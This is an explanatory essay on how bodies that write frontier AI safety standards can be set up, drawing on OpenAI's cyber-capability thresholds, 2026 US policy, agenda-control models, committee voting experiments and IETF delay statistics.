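# How to set up the bodies that write frontier AI safety standards: government-chaired committees, standing independent bodies and temporary panels

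## What a frontier AI safety standard is, and three kinds of body that write one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems developers build on them. A frontier AI safety standard specifies in writing a test, threshold, safeguard or process for such models, precisely enough for an outsider to check whether a developer followed it. It might state how to test whether a model can attack computer networks, when the developer must restrict access to that model, and what the developer must record.

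Few shared standards of this kind exist, and governments and companies are now deciding who should write them. Most proposals involve a committee chaired by a public official, a permanent organisation outside government, or a panel of experts that disbands after delivering its text. The choice affects who controls the agenda, whether developers and the public accept the standards, and how long the body and its standards last.

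### What counts as a standard

There is no single agreed definition of a standard. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, uses the definition shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under this definition, a standard is a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Other scholars also count rules from business consortia and other informal expert bodies. This broader definition suits frontier AI better, because companies, consortia and government institutes have produced much of the detailed testing guidance without going through ISO.

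Standards also differ in what they regulate. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, distinguish technical standards, such as a uniform procedure for testing reliability, from management standards, which cover how a firm organises itself to handle risk. Roberts and Ziosi also distinguish standards, which set rules and processes, from specifications, which set detailed requirements. A standard for a shipping container only has to give the dimensions, but a standard for evaluating an AI model also needs a specification, such as a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, before anyone can run the test. If a body writes only the standard, someone else decides what counts as a pass. The definition at the start of this section covers both standards and specifications.

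### A worked case: dangerous cyber capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, illustrates the four components that a shared standard would need. It is not a standard in the ISO sense, because one company wrote it for itself.

The task set OpenAI lists for its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex includes professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It also includes a "cyber range" that simulates a network, an outside evaluation by the security firm Irregular, and CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued software flaws.

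**Pass mark.** The framework has two relevant levels, "High" and "Critical". According to TechInformed, a model reaches "High" if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws unknown to the defender, or meaningfully assist complex and stealthy intrusions into enterprise or industrial networks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a "Critical" model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

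The High level requires safeguards that OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes as layered protections against malicious users, while the company tries to keep the same capabilities available to defenders. The Critical level requires stronger protection during development as well as before release. GPT-6 Astra is the first model at that level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that ChatGPT users may have to review a flagged action and that a flagged task sent through the programming interface will stop. OpenAI warned that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, so whoever sets them also decides how much of that disruption is acceptable.

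**Record.** On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026), which states the level the model reached and the protections that followed.

The pass mark is the weak part, because both levels are described in words, with no rule for deciding from a test score whether a model has reached them. TechInformed reported that capture-the-flag performance rose from 27% on GPT-5 to 76% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within a few months, but those figures alone do not show whether a model can breach a well-defended network, so the decision requires judgement. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence, because it could not rule the level out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reached the same kind of conclusion about Astra and the Critical level, based on test results and expert assessments, and OpenAI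 confirmed the level about three weeks later after further evaluations.

An outside drafting body would have to replace much of this judgement with written rules. It would need to specify, for instance, how many of a fixed set of network scenarios a model may complete unaided before the safeguard is required, how many attempts the model gets, and which tools it can use. It would also need to specify what happens when the result is unclear, which is common in OpenAI's record.

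### Writing, testing, auditing and enforcing

Writing the standard is one job among several. Testing applies the standard to a particular model. Auditing checks whether a firm did what its own documents claim. Enforcement attaches a legal consequence to failure. Current arrangements combine these jobs in different ways:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs a centre that does some of the first two. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre helps industry to develop voluntary standards and also leads unclassified evaluations of models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI since September 2026.)
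- The executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified cyber benchmark and a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing.
- The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September concerns checking. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, an internal team that verifies them, and outside audits.

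Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue for separating the functions from the outset and funding each separately. Two of the three formerly held senior AI posts at the NSA and NIST. Under their plan, only neutral, non-industry money would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a public-interest record would carry out the evaluations. The plan is meant to prevent AI companies from buying influence over how they are tested.

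Complete separation would have a drawback that their plan does not remove. The people best able to write a workable cyber test are often those who run such tests, and Roberts and Ziosi find much of that skill in consortia and government AI safety institutes. Separate budgets are feasible, but a drafting body that never hears from evaluators would probably write poor tests.

### How a voluntary text gains force

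A standard does not bind anyone by itself. Mueller and Yoo argue that standards differ from law because they are voluntary, and that the market mainly drives their adoption. A standard can become binding in several ways.

A legislature can make the standard legally binding by referring to it in a statute. A softer version is the presumption of conformity, where the regulator presumes that a developer who follows the standard has met the legal duty, but the developer can prove compliance in another way. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach, and the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC draft the standards. Roberts and Ziosi expect the presumption to lead to significant take-up of those standards, even though they are not mandatory. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions.

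Courts can also give a standard legal weight before any legislature has mentioned it. A judge in a negligence case may treat compliance with a recognised standard as evidence that a developer took reasonable care, and a departure from it as evidence that the developer did not.

Buyers can also change their suppliers' behaviour by demanding certification, as dominant customers do in some sectors. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed doubted that this would be as effective for AI, because customers are spread over many sectors and a certificate may lose its value when the model changes. They said most international AI standards have had low adoption so far, with the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 a partial exception.

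Governments can also put pressure on developers without imposing a legal duty. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the June order voluntary in form but points to the institutions it builds, including the classified benchmarks and a pre-release review window. Developers may decline to hand over a model, but Breaking Defense (2026) noted that they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. It quoted Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objected that the label "covered frontier model" is not voluntary. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that developers probably comply because resisting would leave them worse off. She is inferring their motives, but she can point to a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order while officials were preparing the framework.

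### The three structures

The table sets out the usual form of each structure. Real bodies depart from it in one respect or another.

| | Government-chaired committee | Standing independent body | Temporary panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | A public official | A person chosen under the body's own rules | Usually an expert whom the convener names |
| Members | The responsible government office appoints them | Members join, or national bodies send them, under published rules | The convener appoints them for the task |
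| Funding | Public budget | Fees, sales, grants or industry contributions | The convener's budget, often with unpaid experts |
| Founding instrument | Statute, executive order or ministerial decision | Charter, sometimes with recognition in law | Terms of reference or a contract |
| End date | Often none, but a later government may close it | None | Delivery of the text |

The labels mix two separate questions. "Government-chaired" says who presides, "temporary" says how long the body exists, and "standing independent" answers both at once. A public official can perfectly well chair a temporary panel. Laid out separately, the two questions give four cells:

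| | Permanent | Temporary |
|---|---|---|
| **Public official in charge** | CAISSI, at NIST | Super Intelligence Force |
| **Chair from outside government** | The ISO/IEC committee on AI | The expert groups behind the European code of practice for general-purpose AI |

Some of these placements are approximate. CAISSI is a centre within an agency, not a committee, and it helps with standards more than it issues them. The director of national intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to advise the president, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The force may continue after that deadline. In the European case, independent experts held the chairs, but a public authority convened them.

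If a short-lived committee chaired by an official produces nothing useful, that case alone is not enough to tell whether the cause was the official's control or the committee's short life. Comparing two temporary bodies with different kinds of chair, or two government bodies with different lifespans, gives better evidence.

### Agenda control, legitimacy and durability

**Agenda control** is the power to decide which questions a body takes up, who writes the first draft and which amendments reach a vote. Mueller and Yoo observe that standards organisations each have their own rules on participation, agenda-setting and voting, and that these rules can significantly influence the content of the standard. Control also depends on who has time to take part. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid corporate delegates who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society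 experts who struggle to find five. Where drafting takes that much time, people with the funding to put in the hours tend to write the first draft.

A standard has **legitimacy** when both those it binds and those it protects accept it as rightly made. They may accept it because of who took part, how they decided, or how well the standard works. One sign of legitimacy is that developers adopt the standard even though they face no penalty for refusing. The other is that outsiders with no stake in the body rely on its work, as when a foreign regulator accepts its test results or a civil society group cites them. A standard can show one sign without the other. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies in the White House briefing agreed to the federal testing framework, while CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*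 reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to the administration to demand that the framework be published.

**Durability** means both how long the body survives and how long its standards stay in use and up to date. The evidence for the body is the clause in its founding document on how it can be closed, especially whether one official can close it alone or a legislature must act. The evidence for the standards is how the date of their last revision compares with the release dates of the models they cover. Regulators may use a panel's text for years after the panel dissolves on schedule, and a permanent committee may oversee an outdated test that every new model passes.

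### Independence from government and from industry

"Independent" can mean free of government direction or free of industry influence, and a body may have one without the other. The usual reference point is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. The industry funds it, and a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that the three developers plan a body of their own modelled on FINRA. Such a body would have some independence from government but very little from the firms whose models it judges.

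Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities. FINRA addresses this problem by having more public governors than industry representatives on its board. Nguyen and colleagues consider this insufficient because the public members' interests can shift over time and change the board's priorities.

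Public funding does not guarantee independence either. NIST gives CAISI the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the centre serves a government policy while it assesses risk. It also relies on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their models, which gives those developers some leverage over what it can examine. Nguyen and colleagues propose multiyear agreements that tie funding and access together, including access to internal models, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either.

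### Why frontier AI is hard to standardise

The measurements are immature. Nguyen and colleagues point out that benchmarks saturate, with leading models scoring so near the top that the test no longer separates them, and that published results often don't state their uncertainty. They advise a new body to certify processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model's score on one date, and to describe its early findings as provisional. This is sensible, but it makes the standard a weaker check, because a firm can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model.

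Very few companies build frontier models, and they hold much of the expertise and control all access to the models. Outside evaluators usually work at a developer's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described several of these developers, including OpenAI, as largely absent from the traditional standards organisations. They explained that internet companies needed common standards for their products to connect, whereas a safety standard limits harm to other people and a model runs just as well without it. A body that drafts safety standards must therefore either attract the firms it intends to constrain or have legal backing.

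Some findings are too sensitive to publish, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. The US government has withheld far more than that. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. According to CBS News, neither the administration nor the companies have to release results or even confirm that a review took place. Such a framework may still improve security, but nobody outside the process can check compliance with it, which is the main purpose of a standard. De Mooy proposes a compromise from export control, where the government has long published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, which would at least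 tell developers when to expect a review, although cyber capability can't yet be expressed as a simple number like key length.

Models also change faster than committees can write standards. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and designated one as Critical in September, so a standard begun in February would still have been a draft in September. Fast-track procedures exist, but Roberts and Ziosi consider them still too slow, and more open to corporate capture because the text receives less scrutiny. Wider participation can slow the work further, as newcomers reopen points that were nearly settled. Mueller and Yoo count speed among the advantages of private standards, but they compare standards bodies with legislatures, while Roberts and Ziosi compare them with the pace of model development.

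Roberts and Ziosi would have the traditional organisations write higher-level process standards on well-understood problems and leave the granular tests to quicker partners, such as consortia and AI safety institutes. Their case study concerned fairness in language models, and they do not claim that it generalises to every area of AI, but the argument about timing seems to apply to cyber testing too. A rule that a developer must test before release and record the result could still be useful after a two-year drafting process. The task set and the pass mark would be out of date by then, so someone with the staff and the authority needs to revise them every few months.

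## Formal models and laboratory experiments on agenda control

It is hard to tell how much the chair's control of the agenda mattered in a real committee, because nobody can see what the same members would have agreed under different rules. Formal models and laboratory experiments hold the members' wishes fixed and change only the rules. Economists and political scientists built the ones below to study public budgets, club decisions and compatibility standards, which let one firm's equipment work with another's. None of them concerns AI, so each result applies to AI standards bodies only as far as its assumptions hold there.

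### When only the chair may propose

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied spending decisions in which one official or board (the "agenda setter") writes the proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets in advance, such as zero or last year's budget.

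Standard theory predicts that majority voting leads to the median voter's preferred level, which as many voters find too low as too high. This assumes that someone can put that level to a vote. A setter with a monopoly on proposals has no reason to do so, and the median voter must then choose between the setter's proposal and the fallback.

The same logic applies to a committee that writes a safety standard. For example, a committee might have nine members and a stringency scale where higher numbers mean stricter testing. The members' preferred levels are 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10, and the existing standard is at 2. Each member votes for whichever option is closer to their own preferred level. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, a member who is indifferent votes yes.

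If any member may propose an amendment and five votes pass it, the committee settles on 6. The five members who prefer 6 or more will vote to raise any lower level to 6, and the five who prefer 6 or less will vote to lower any higher level to 6.

Now suppose that only the chair can propose and there is a single vote. A chair who prefers 9 proposes 9. The halfway point between 2 and 9 is 5.5, so the members at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 vote yes and the proposal passes with five votes. The member at 6 would much prefer 6, but only the chair can propose it. A chair who prefers 3 proposes 3, and everyone except the member at 2 votes yes. The same nine people therefore adopt either 9 or 3, depending on who chairs.

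A higher voting threshold limits the strict chair. If a proposal needs six votes, a proposal of 9 fails because only five members support it. The chair must win over the member at 5, who is equally far from 2 and 8 and so accepts 8 but nothing higher, which makes the result 8. Under unanimity, the standard stays at 2 because the member at 2 already has the level they want and rejects every change.

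The highest level a chair can pass is 2*p* − *s*, where *p* is the preferred level of the last member whose vote the chair needs and *s* is the existing level. With majority voting *p* is 6, so the ceiling is 10 when the existing standard is at 2, 8 when it is at 4, and 7 when it is at 5. At 6 the chair can't raise it at all. This is Romer and Rosenthal's main result: the worse the fallback is for the voters, the more the setter can extract from them. (The formula is simpler than their general case, in which the decisive voter need not be the median one and can change as the fallback changes.)

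They proposed a test in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit. The limit was based on the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. If the model is right, districts that spent little in 1916 should later have had larger school budgets, other things being equal, because a no vote would have left their schools nearly unfunded.

The result implies that an expiry date can strengthen whoever drafts the replacement standard. Romer and Rosenthal suggest that sunset laws, which end a programme unless the legislature renews it, may strengthen the agency that writes the renewal proposal, at least for programmes that most legislators want to keep. In the nine-member committee, a permanent standard at 5 limits the strict chair to 7. If that standard lapses on a fixed date and the level returns to 2, the same chair can get 9. A legislature that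 adds an expiry date to force a review should therefore let someone other than the chair draft a replacement too.

A government-chaired committee is close to this model when the chair's office also controls the drafts. Its decisions can be expected to come quickly, follow the chair's preference and change when the chair is replaced. After a strict chair has obtained a standard of 9, a new government may appoint a chair who prefers 3. The members at 2, 3, 4 and 5 prefer 3 to 9, the member at 6 is indifferent but will accept 3, and the standard drops by six levels. A later strict chair can push it back to 9 in the same way, even though none of the other members has changed their mind.

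Requiring six votes nearly removes this swing. The strict chair gets a standard at level 8, the lenient successor can lower it only to 6, and after that neither can change it. With the higher threshold, a strict government's first standard is one level lower, but its successor cannot undo it completely.

A standing independent body whose members can all submit and amend drafts should settle near the middle of their views and stay there as long as its membership doesn't change. A temporary panel could work the same way while it allows amendments, which may be for months. But in its last days there is time for only one more draft, and whoever writes it has the same monopoly as Romer and Rosenthal's setter. Requiring the chair to circulate competing options before the final draft would weaken that monopoly.

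### How committees behaved in the laboratory

The order of votes can give a chair power even when others write the proposals. Three blocs of equal size might rank three draft tests as follows: the first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two blocs to one. If the chair starts with A against B, A wins that vote but loses to C, so C is chosen. Starting with B against C results in A, and starting with A against C results in B. As long as members vote for the option they prefer at each step, the chair can pick the winner by choosing the first pair. *No Way Out* (2025), a theoretical paper on agenda manipulation, lists academic committees, international negotiations and boardrooms among the places that use similar step-by-step votes.

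*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) began with a decision facing the researchers' flying club. The club was to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about the rest. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda. They applied their theory to the club's decision and then tested it in several series of experiments. Levine and Plott (1975) first described the project in a working paper.

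They concluded that, within some range of circumstances, a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they did not know how wide that range was. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) added the qualification that the effect was clear in experiments that severely restricted conversation among committee members. Delegates to a standards committee talk between meetings and can agree on a common plan against the chair. The laboratory result therefore applies best where members deal mainly with the secretariat rather than each other, for instance when each member submits written comments and sees only the next draft.

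*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978) compared predictions from economics, sociology, political science and game theory with the choices of committees whose members had relatively fixed preferences. The best predictor was consistently the core, which under majority rule is the outcome that no majority would vote to replace. In the nine-member committee with free amendment, the core is 6, so the result supports the view that open procedures pull a committee towards the middle.

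Fiorina and Plott also found considerably different results between their two stakes conditions, and took this as a reason to doubt experiments whose subjects had little or no motivation. Delegates whose employers stand to gain or lose from a safety standard are highly motivated, so experiments with real incentives are the more relevant laboratory evidence.

The core depends on the procedure because the rules determine which groups can replace one outcome with another. Kormendi and Plott (1980) varied those rules in *Committee decisions under alternative procedural rules* and found the core a relatively accurate predictor of outcomes in every case. That gives some support to working out a separate prediction for each structure, as the nine-member example does.

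Two later experiments raise doubts about how well these results apply to a standing body. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) reused two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences but had each committee decide repeatedly. The results moved away from the core as the experiment went on. A temporary panel that delivers one text is closer to the original design than a permanent committee that meets for years.

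The other experiment, reported in Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, had committees vote on a series of yes-or-no proposals known in advance. Members traded votes, which favoured the proposals that came up early. Chairs who controlled the order arranged it to their own advantage, and other members punished them only weakly because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did. A convener should therefore not rely on members to discipline a self-interested chair, and might instead rotate the chair or fix the order of business in the founding document.

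### Consensus as a contest of delay

Standards organisations usually require consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest. This rule protects minorities from the chair, but it also lets any important interest gain power by holding out.

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee, where firms negotiate before committing themselves, with a market, where one firm commits itself first and others may follow. For AI, the market route would be a leading developer publishing its own test and its competitors copying it. Farrell and Saloner found that the committee was slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and that it did better overall even after allowing for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which firms negotiated but remained free to act alone,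 did better still. By this reasoning, a drafting body need not ask developers to suspend their own frameworks while it works.

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe 2009, a working paper published in a journal in 2012) examines the delay more closely. Two firms each sponsor a proposal and know the quality of their own but not of the other's. They cannot pay each other or compromise, so each holds out until one gives in, which economists call a war of attrition. Both firms gain from a better standard, but the firm whose proposal wins gets a larger share (*W*) than the loser (*L*). Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, which is 0 when the firms share equally and 1 when the winner gets twice as much as the loser.

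A firm with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer and the better proposal eventually wins, but time is lost. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their equation means that a firm with quality *q* gives in once delay has reduced the value of an agreement to (1 − *q*²)^*v* of its initial level. If *v* = 1 and two good proposals have quality 0.90 and 0.95, the firm with the weaker one concedes only when 19% of the value is left, and the committee gains 0.05 in quality.

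Farrell and Simcoe therefore consider two alternatives. The committee could choose at random immediately, or a neutral participant could let the firms hold out for a while and then choose at random. The table applies their formulas to the same range of qualities and shows the average quality of the adopted proposal, discounted for delay. The best possible figure is 0.67, the average quality of the better of two proposals.

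| Winner's share compared with loser's | Hold out until one concedes | Random choice at once | Neutral tie-break at the best moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Twice as large | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Three times as large | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Consensus works well without help when participants have little vested interest. When they have a lot, even tossing a coin is better than waiting for consensus. The neutral participant improves on both waiting and tossing a coin because the weakest proposals drop out early. This person only needs to have no stake in the result and to know how strong the vested interests are. They don't need to know which proposal is better.

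A standing independent body is therefore likely to be slow when several developers have built their own tests and would have to replace them if the body adopted another firm's. Simcoe found a similar link between vested interest and delay in data on internet standards. *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell 1996) lists starting early among the ways to reduce delay, along with different voting rules and intellectual property policies. For AI, starting early would mean agreeing on a test before developers have invested in their own.

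Some organisations already relax strict consensus. Farrell and Simcoe cite OASIS, a software standards consortium, which lets two-thirds of its members approve a text if no more than a quarter object. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) requires that no single interest group form a majority of a consensus body. Such rules can give neutral members the deciding vote.

A government chair could also break ties, as long as the government has no favourite among the proposals. If it does, Romer and Rosenthal's model applies again. A dominant firm can have a similar effect without any formal power. Farrell and Simcoe point out that when everyone expects one firm to set the standard, the others may concede at once, and they suggest IBM and AT&T as historical examples. The work then finishes quickly, but without the delay that would have tested the dominant firm's proposal against the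 others.

The contest also favors participants who can afford to wait. In the model, firms differ only in the quality of their proposals, so the firm with the better proposal holds out longer. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms are often more eager for a standard than large ones, so a large firm may win with the worse proposal. Civil society groups are in an even weaker position because they have few paid hours for standards work.

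### What a fixed end date does

The main feature of a temporary panel is its deadline. Whether the deadline reduces delay depends on what happens if it passes without an agreement.

In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a deadline works best when a government agency will choose a standard on that date but will accept an earlier agreement from the industry. If the date is too early, many firms hold out until the last moment and then concede together. If it is too late, concessions stop some time before it because the remaining firms would rather risk the agency's decision than concede. A late deadline is worse than one at the best moment because it only adds delay.

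The threat is weak if the panel just dissolves when nothing is agreed, because the firms know they still want a standard and can start again under another convener, using what they learned about each other in the first attempt.

Farrell and Simcoe assume that both firms prefer either proposal to having no standard. This may not hold for AI safety standards, because developers don't need a common safety test for their models to work, and some may prefer no standard at all. Those developers have a reason to wait for a temporary panel's end date. Under unanimity, the member at 2 in the nine-member committee can block every change until the panel dissolves, and loses nothing by doing so.

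A temporary panel therefore needs a fallback that the reluctant members like less than a compromise. For example, a law might require a regulator to adopt the chair's last draft if the panel fails to agree. This would give the reluctant members a reason to compromise, but it would also give the chair much of the agenda control that a consensus rule was supposed to limit. A fallback written by someone else, such as an existing foreign standard, would give the chair less of that control.

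### Choosing a friendly forum

Developers can also decide where to take a proposal. In Farrell and Simcoe's summary, Lerner and Tirole's 2006 article *A Model of Forum Shopping* treats a standards organisation as a certifier whose approval persuades users to adopt a technology. Some organisations are more sympathetic to the firms that sell the technology, and others to its users. The firm chooses the friendliest organisation whose approval will still persuade users.

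An example shows why the developer doesn't always choose the most lenient body. Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and neither the developer nor its customers know where. Three bodies approve models that score above 2, 4 and 6 respectively, so customers who see an approval can expect an average safety of 6, 7 or 8, depending on the body. If customers insist on at least 7, the developer goes to the second body. The strictest body would also satisfy them, but the model is more likely to fail there. If customers accept 6, the developer goes to the most lenient body.

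How strict a standing independent body is when it has competitors therefore depends on its audience. Competition among forums will probably lead to weak standards if customers and insurers can't tell one certificate from another, but it need not if they know what they need. The people most at risk from a dangerous model may also not be its customers, in which case their concerns don't affect the developer's choice of forum. A government-chaired committee removes that choice within one country if its standard is legally binding, but if it issues voluntary guidance, developers can still choose a different forum. This difference matters for the 2026 proposals for new bodies. Developers have less to choose from once a convener has appointed a temporary panel, but they may still lobby over who convenes it.

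### How well the assumptions fit frontier AI

The nine-member example places every view on a single line from lenient to strict, but a real cyber standard involves several questions, including how hard the test is, what safeguards follow and how much the developer must publish. A security agency may want a hard test and secret results, while a civil society group may care most about publication. With more than one question, there is often no median position. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule: Dynamic Theories and Experimental Results* notes that an outcome no majority would replace usually does not exist, but that when one does, it predicts the committee's decision well. Without such an outcome, the chair's control over the order of votes matters more, as in the example with tests A, B and C. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* reports that in earlier experiments, committees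 without such an outcome were not substantially less stable. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiments did not show that the chair had less influence over where those committees settled.

The models also assume that members know what each option would do. In Romer and Rosenthal's version, the setter even knows exactly how every voter will vote. A chair drafting an AI standard has to guess, because the developers know much more about their own costs and models. If the member at 6 actually prefers 5, the strict chair's proposal of 9 gets only four votes and the standard stays at 2. A cautious chair would propose 8, which would pass with six votes. This uncertainty makes a chair's monopoly less valuable and gives developers a reason to keep their real limits private.

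Members may also change their minds when new test results arrive. Fiorina and Plott stated that their committees were making decisions, not solving problems. Much of the work on a frontier AI test is problem-solving, such as determining whether a simulated network is realistic enough. On such questions, a chair with a good technical staff may persuade members who were initially opposed, and none of these models includes that possibility.

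Membership can also change. If the members at 2 and 3 leave, the median of the remaining seven rises from 6 to 7. The text becomes stricter, but two developers may no longer follow it. A government office that appoints the members can get the same increase without changing any voting rule by adding two people who prefer 9 and 10. Control over appointments is therefore a form of agenda control, and the rules on who may join or leave a body deserve as much attention as the rules on who may propose.

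Romer and Rosenthal treat the fallback as fixed, but in frontier AI it weakens as benchmarks saturate, so a standard set at 5 may soon protect no better than one set at 2. Members who want protection will then accept a much stricter replacement than they would have chosen freely, which gives the chair as much power as an expiry date would have. Frequent small revisions keep the fallback close to what most members want and so limit the chair's power.

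## Statistical studies and surveys: speed, survival and public trust

Studies of real drafting bodies can measure how long the work took, how often someone challenged the result, and what the people involved thought of it. Unlike the models and experiments, they can't hold members' wishes fixed. Much of this evidence comes from internet standards and US environmental rules. None of the studies below compares the three structures or concerns frontier AI.

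### Commercial interest and delay in internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standing independent body, writes the standards that computers use to exchange data over the internet. Academic and government researchers dominated it in its early years, but people from private organisations made up about half of its participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. Its standards also took longer to finish, rising from an average of 490 days for those first submitted as drafts in 1993 to 1,002 days for those submitted in 2001.

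*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) examined whether commercial interest caused the delay. The final version, published in the *American Economic Review* (Simcoe, 2012), likewise links the delay to conflict over who gains from a standard.

At the IETF, anyone can submit a draft to a working group. The group must reach "rough consensus", which requires support from well over half of the active participants, and its chair decides whether it has done so. A steering group of about 20 people then reviews the text and invites final comments from the whole organisation.

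Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups, all submitted between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. For each group, he calculated the commercial share of email domains on its mailing list in the previous year. He called this the "suit-to-beard ratio".

The more commercial groups may also have worked on harder problems, so simply comparing them with less commercial groups would be misleading. Simcoe dealt with this by using a second kind of IETF document, the experimental proposals and implementation advice that the organisation publishes without endorsing. These go through the same review as standards, often in the same working group, but nobody has to comply with them, so firms have little reason to fight over them. Conflict over commercial advantage should therefore delay only the standards, while a difficult technology or a slow chair should delay both kinds of document.

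His basic equation, leaving out the control variables, is:

*T* = *αS* + *βC* + *τ*(*C* × *S*)

*T* is the number of days a document took, *C* is the commercial share of the group in percentage points, and *S* is 1 for a standard and 0 for an unendorsed document. The coefficient *β* measures any slowdown or speedup in commercial groups that applied to both kinds of document, and *τ* measures the extra delay for standards alone.

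Simcoe estimated *τ* at 7.8 days per percentage point of commercial participation, with a margin of error running from about 4 to 12 days. The gap between standards and unendorsed documents should therefore be 234 days wider in a group that is 90% commercial than in one that is 60% commercial. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, so he concluded that commercialisation added nearly eight months to a typical standard.

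The eight-month figure is the change in the gap between standards and unendorsed documents, and part of that change came from the unendorsed documents getting faster. In the same estimate, for each extra point of commercial participation, unendorsed documents took 3.3 fewer days and standards took only 4.5 more. When Simcoe analysed the standards alone, he found a slowdown of 4.2 days per point, or about four months over the 30 points. The eight-month figure is correct if whatever sped up the unendorsed documents would also have sped up the standards. A slowdown of four to eight months is a reasonable reading of the evidence.

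The records also do not show which kind of document a draft was meant to become until the final round of comments. Authors who met strong opposition might have given up on a standard and published the text without endorsement. To check this, Simcoe counted requirement words, such as "must" and "should", in each first draft and used the counts to predict the authors' original intent. The estimate rose to 12.3 days, with a much wider margin of error, so this problem probably did not inflate the main result. Comparing documents within the same working group gave an estimate of 5.4 days.

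Simcoe did not establish whether the extra months were wasted. In his theoretical model, some delay is worthwhile because the technology improves while the members negotiate. Earlier drafts of the article found that slower standards received more citations, but that may be because important standards attract both more argument and more citations.

The delay also varied by subject, from roughly zero to 11.7 days per point across the IETF's six technical areas. It was longest for standards close to the applications people use, where firms were innovating fastest. Standards for the older, settled layers of the network caused less conflict. A frontier AI test resembles the application standards because it applies to products that developers are still changing and competing over.

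The gap between standards and unendorsed documents was also about five months wider for proposals from universities and non-profit organisations. Simcoe suggests that these participants had less to offer in exchange for support, because they usually worked on one or two standards and could not trade patents or votes across several committees. The effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when he compared documents within the same group. It is still a reason to check whether civil society proposals in an AI standards body wait longer than those from developers.

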